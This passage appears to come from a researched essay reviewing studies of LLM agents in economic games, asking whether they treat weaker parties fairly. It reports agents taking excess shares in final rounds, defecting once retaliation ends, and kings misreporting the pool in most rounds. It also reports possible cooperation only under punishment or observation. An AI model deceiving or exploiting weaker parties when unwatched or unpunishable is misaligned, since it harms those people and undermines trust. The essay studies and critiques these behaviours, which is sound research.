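The pool's survival doesn't show that the agents were fair either. GPT-5's boss sustained the pool in every run, but it took about $30 a round while each worker took about $9. On those figures, the boss earned 25.75 per round and each worker 18.75. The workers offset the boss's larger share by taking less themselves. The pattern reversed with Gemini 3.1 Flash, where the peasants took more than an equal share in every round and the king did so in only one of 12.

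In the surviving run that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. Taking $15 instead of $24 cost it only 0.75 a round, so for 11 rounds it behaved much as a selfish king with foresight would. An o3 king that preserved its pool also took small amounts early and a large share at the end.

The last round tests fairness separately from foresight, because the king no longer has a reason to preserve the pool for later rounds. Each extra dollar he takes earns him 1/3 of a dollar and costs him 1/4, a net gain of 1/12, while the three peasants together lose 3/4. By taking $75, GPT-4o's king gained $6.25 and cost each peasant $18.75. A king who gave each peasant's payoff even one-eighth of the weight he gave his own would have left the money in the pool.

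Borah calls GPT-4o the model closest to humans because, as king, it took $17.40 in the first round, close to the human kings' average of $18.16. But the human game had only one round, so GPT-4o's last round is the better comparison. In that round, it took about four times as much as the average human king.

### Which tests of impartiality have researchers run?

One of the four tests of impartiality is whether an agent stays fair when the dealings are about to end, and the sudden change in the last round is a result on that test. Researchers can run it easily because they only have to tell the players when the game will stop.

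Agents in SovSIM took more than the sustainable share even among equals. Llama's four agents did so in one-twelfth of their choices and earned 920 in total. That total is exactly what they would earn by taking $15 each for 11 rounds, which earns the group 80 per round, and $30 each in the last, which earns it 40. The one-twelfth figure fits the same pattern. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash have the same two figures. A separate count in the paper lists no such excess among equals for Llama, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

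AI models differ in how often they cooperate when the other player can no longer retaliate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were games of cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and most lasted ten rounds, with the number announced in advance. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57 per cent of final rounds, whereas people usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of them.

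Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round but in only 57 per cent of final rounds, a drop that may reflect its partners' behaviour rather than growing selfishness as the end approached. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a partner defected. If about 59 per cent of its partners cooperated in round nine, these habits alone would produce the final rate. The model would then be playing close to Tit for Tat, and still returning cooperation in the last round, when it could no longer gain from doing so. Affonso takes the result as a sign that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have worked out that the last round is different. The evidence is thin, since the newest models played each combination of game and opponent only once, against simple programs with fixed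 strategies.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large drifted towards defection near the end of games. Failing this test is therefore common but not universal.

#### When the other party loses power

The boss and king versions of SovSIM differ only in how much the last player can take, so comparing them comes close to testing what happens when the other party loses power. Averaged over the six main models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The contrast was clearest for GPT-5, whose pool always survived with a boss and never with a king.

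But the peasants still had some power. Together they could take $90 of the $120 before the king moved, so the king's future income depended on their restraint. An agent playing the king could hold back because it needed the peasants to hold back too. A proper test would keep the peasants dependent on the pool but remove their ability to damage it.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate only when someone can punish them. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then shared equally. In some versions, one agent was a manager who could fine or reward the others. Without a manager or any communication, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in almost every round. Copies of Grok 3 contributed only 16 per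 cent of the time under those conditions, but always contributed when there was a manager.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the power to punish made Grok cooperate, which would make it a clear example of conditional fairness, but most of the change may have come from talk. The agents in the games with a manager could also talk to one another, and Grok's copies already contributed 95 per cent of the time when they could talk but had no manager. The results also varied a good deal between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of cases in one set of games without talk or a manager and in 55.5 per cent in another, although the conditions appear to have been the same.

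Seyedin and colleagues also told some agents that the other players were real people. Five of the six models cooperated at least 96 per cent of the time, whatever they were told about the other players. This is only slightly reassuring for humans, because no people took part, the agents cooperated almost all the time anyway, and the supposed humans were as strong as everyone else.

#### When nobody is watching

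In SovSIM, the king announces the size of the pool, like a landowner who weighs the grain alone. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so in every round, and o3 in about nine out of ten. Most kings understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less.

The outcomes suggest that kings didn't understate the pool to protect it. Across the six models, the pool lasted no longer when the king could lie, while kings took a larger share of what the peasants left and payoffs became less equal. But the instructions explicitly allowed the king to announce any amount, true or not, so an agent might reasonably treat lying as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. The result shows that these models will use a permitted lie to gain an advantage over weaker players, but not whether they would cheat without permission.

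Being observed also seems to affect generosity. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave away more money when told that a third party would witness the division. People often do the same.

#### When the other party contributes nothing

The dictator game comes closest to testing how agents treat a party who contributes nothing, because the recipient has no power and adds nothing to the money. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually gave more than people do, and that its choices across several games were consistent with caring about the other player's payoff as much as its own. They tested models from 2023, and cooperation has since changed a great deal from one model generation to the next.

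Offers in ultimatum games are weaker evidence, because they may reflect fear of rejection. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, about as much as people offer or slightly more, while the newest OpenAI models in the study offered less.

Agents may also endorse principles that protect people with little to offer. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment that places groups in a version of Rawls's original position and asks them to choose a rule for distributing income. Human groups and groups of AI agents both favoured maximising total income while guaranteeing a minimum to the worst-off. The AI groups agreed on this rule much more often than the human groups did.

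Binmore's foragers would share food out of self-interest, and these agents may have chosen the guaranteed minimum for the same reason. To find out whether the agents cared about the poor, researchers would have to tell them they were rich and then let them change the rule.

### Motive, imitation and instructions

An agent built on a language model might share equally for at least three reasons. Training may have given it a lasting tendency to care about the other party's payoff. It may be imitating how a person in a story or textbook would act. Or it may be doing what it thinks the prompt asks for. A lasting tendency should persist when the prompt is reworded but the game stays the same, whereas imitation and obedience may depend on the wording.

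In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not affect a player who cares only about the payoffs, because it leaves the incentives unchanged. Pairs of identical models played 10,000 games of ten rounds in five languages.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
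|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Each row compares results across the ten payoff sizes. Grok appears to defect habitually at some sizes and cooperate reliably at others. The effect of payoff size also varied with the language of the prompt, but the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the goal differently from the others, so language may not be the cause. People also respond to the size of the stakes, but usually modestly. A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model values.

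Han and colleagues also began each prompt by telling the agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." Qwen cooperated more often when told it was selfish, by about 68 percentage points at the larger payoffs and 91 at the smallest. Grok also cooperated more when told it was selfish, at every payoff size. Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. The prompt may have confused the models because it described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police by confessing, which harms the other prisoner. Whatever the cause, researchers can't infer that an agent means well because it chose the option they had labelled cooperation.

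Instructions make selfish behaviour just as hard to interpret. Seyedin and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own total earnings, so an agent that kept its tokens was following instructions, as a human employee might. The agents that gave anyway are more interesting, though giving may have seemed the best way to earn more over 20 rounds.

The SovSIM prompts did not tell the agents to maximize their payoff. They gave the rules and a formula for "your payoff" and asked how much the agent would take. Even so, GPT-4o's king wrote in the last round that "My goal is to maximize my payoff this month." It may have cared only about its payoff all along, or it may have written what players in economics textbooks usually say at that point. Its earlier statements are also hard to interpret. Borah asked two people to classify samples of the agents' reasoning, and they judged 90 per cent of those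 from GPT-4o's kings to be concerned with everyone's welfare. But these kings wrote mostly about keeping the pool full, which a selfish king would also want.

Imitation of human writing can't explain everything, because developers train their models on much the same text and the models behave very differently. In Affonso's games of cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. Rates also moved in opposite directions from one generation to the next:

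| Developer | Earliest model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 mini, 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

The models differed much less in games of pure competition or coordination. Affonso suggests that they learn strategy from the training text they have in common and that each company's later training shapes how cooperative they are. This is plausible, but the study only compares finished models, so it can't show which part of the training caused the difference. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. If later training is responsible, developers can influence how an agent treats others, but users can learn little from an agent's good record about how its successor will behave. Companies have already replaced many of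 the models in these studies.

A few changes to SovSIM would give much clearer evidence about how an agent treats weaker parties. The king would play only one round, so he could not be holding back for the sake of later rounds. The peasants would get only what the king left in the pool, and real people would receive their payoffs. Researchers would state no goal, avoid familiar words such as "king", and repeat the game with larger and smaller payoffs. They could also vary how much the peasants lose for each dollar the king gains, to find when he stops taking. With the original game's payoffs, a king who still took the money would be giving each peasant at most one-ninth of the weight he gave himself.
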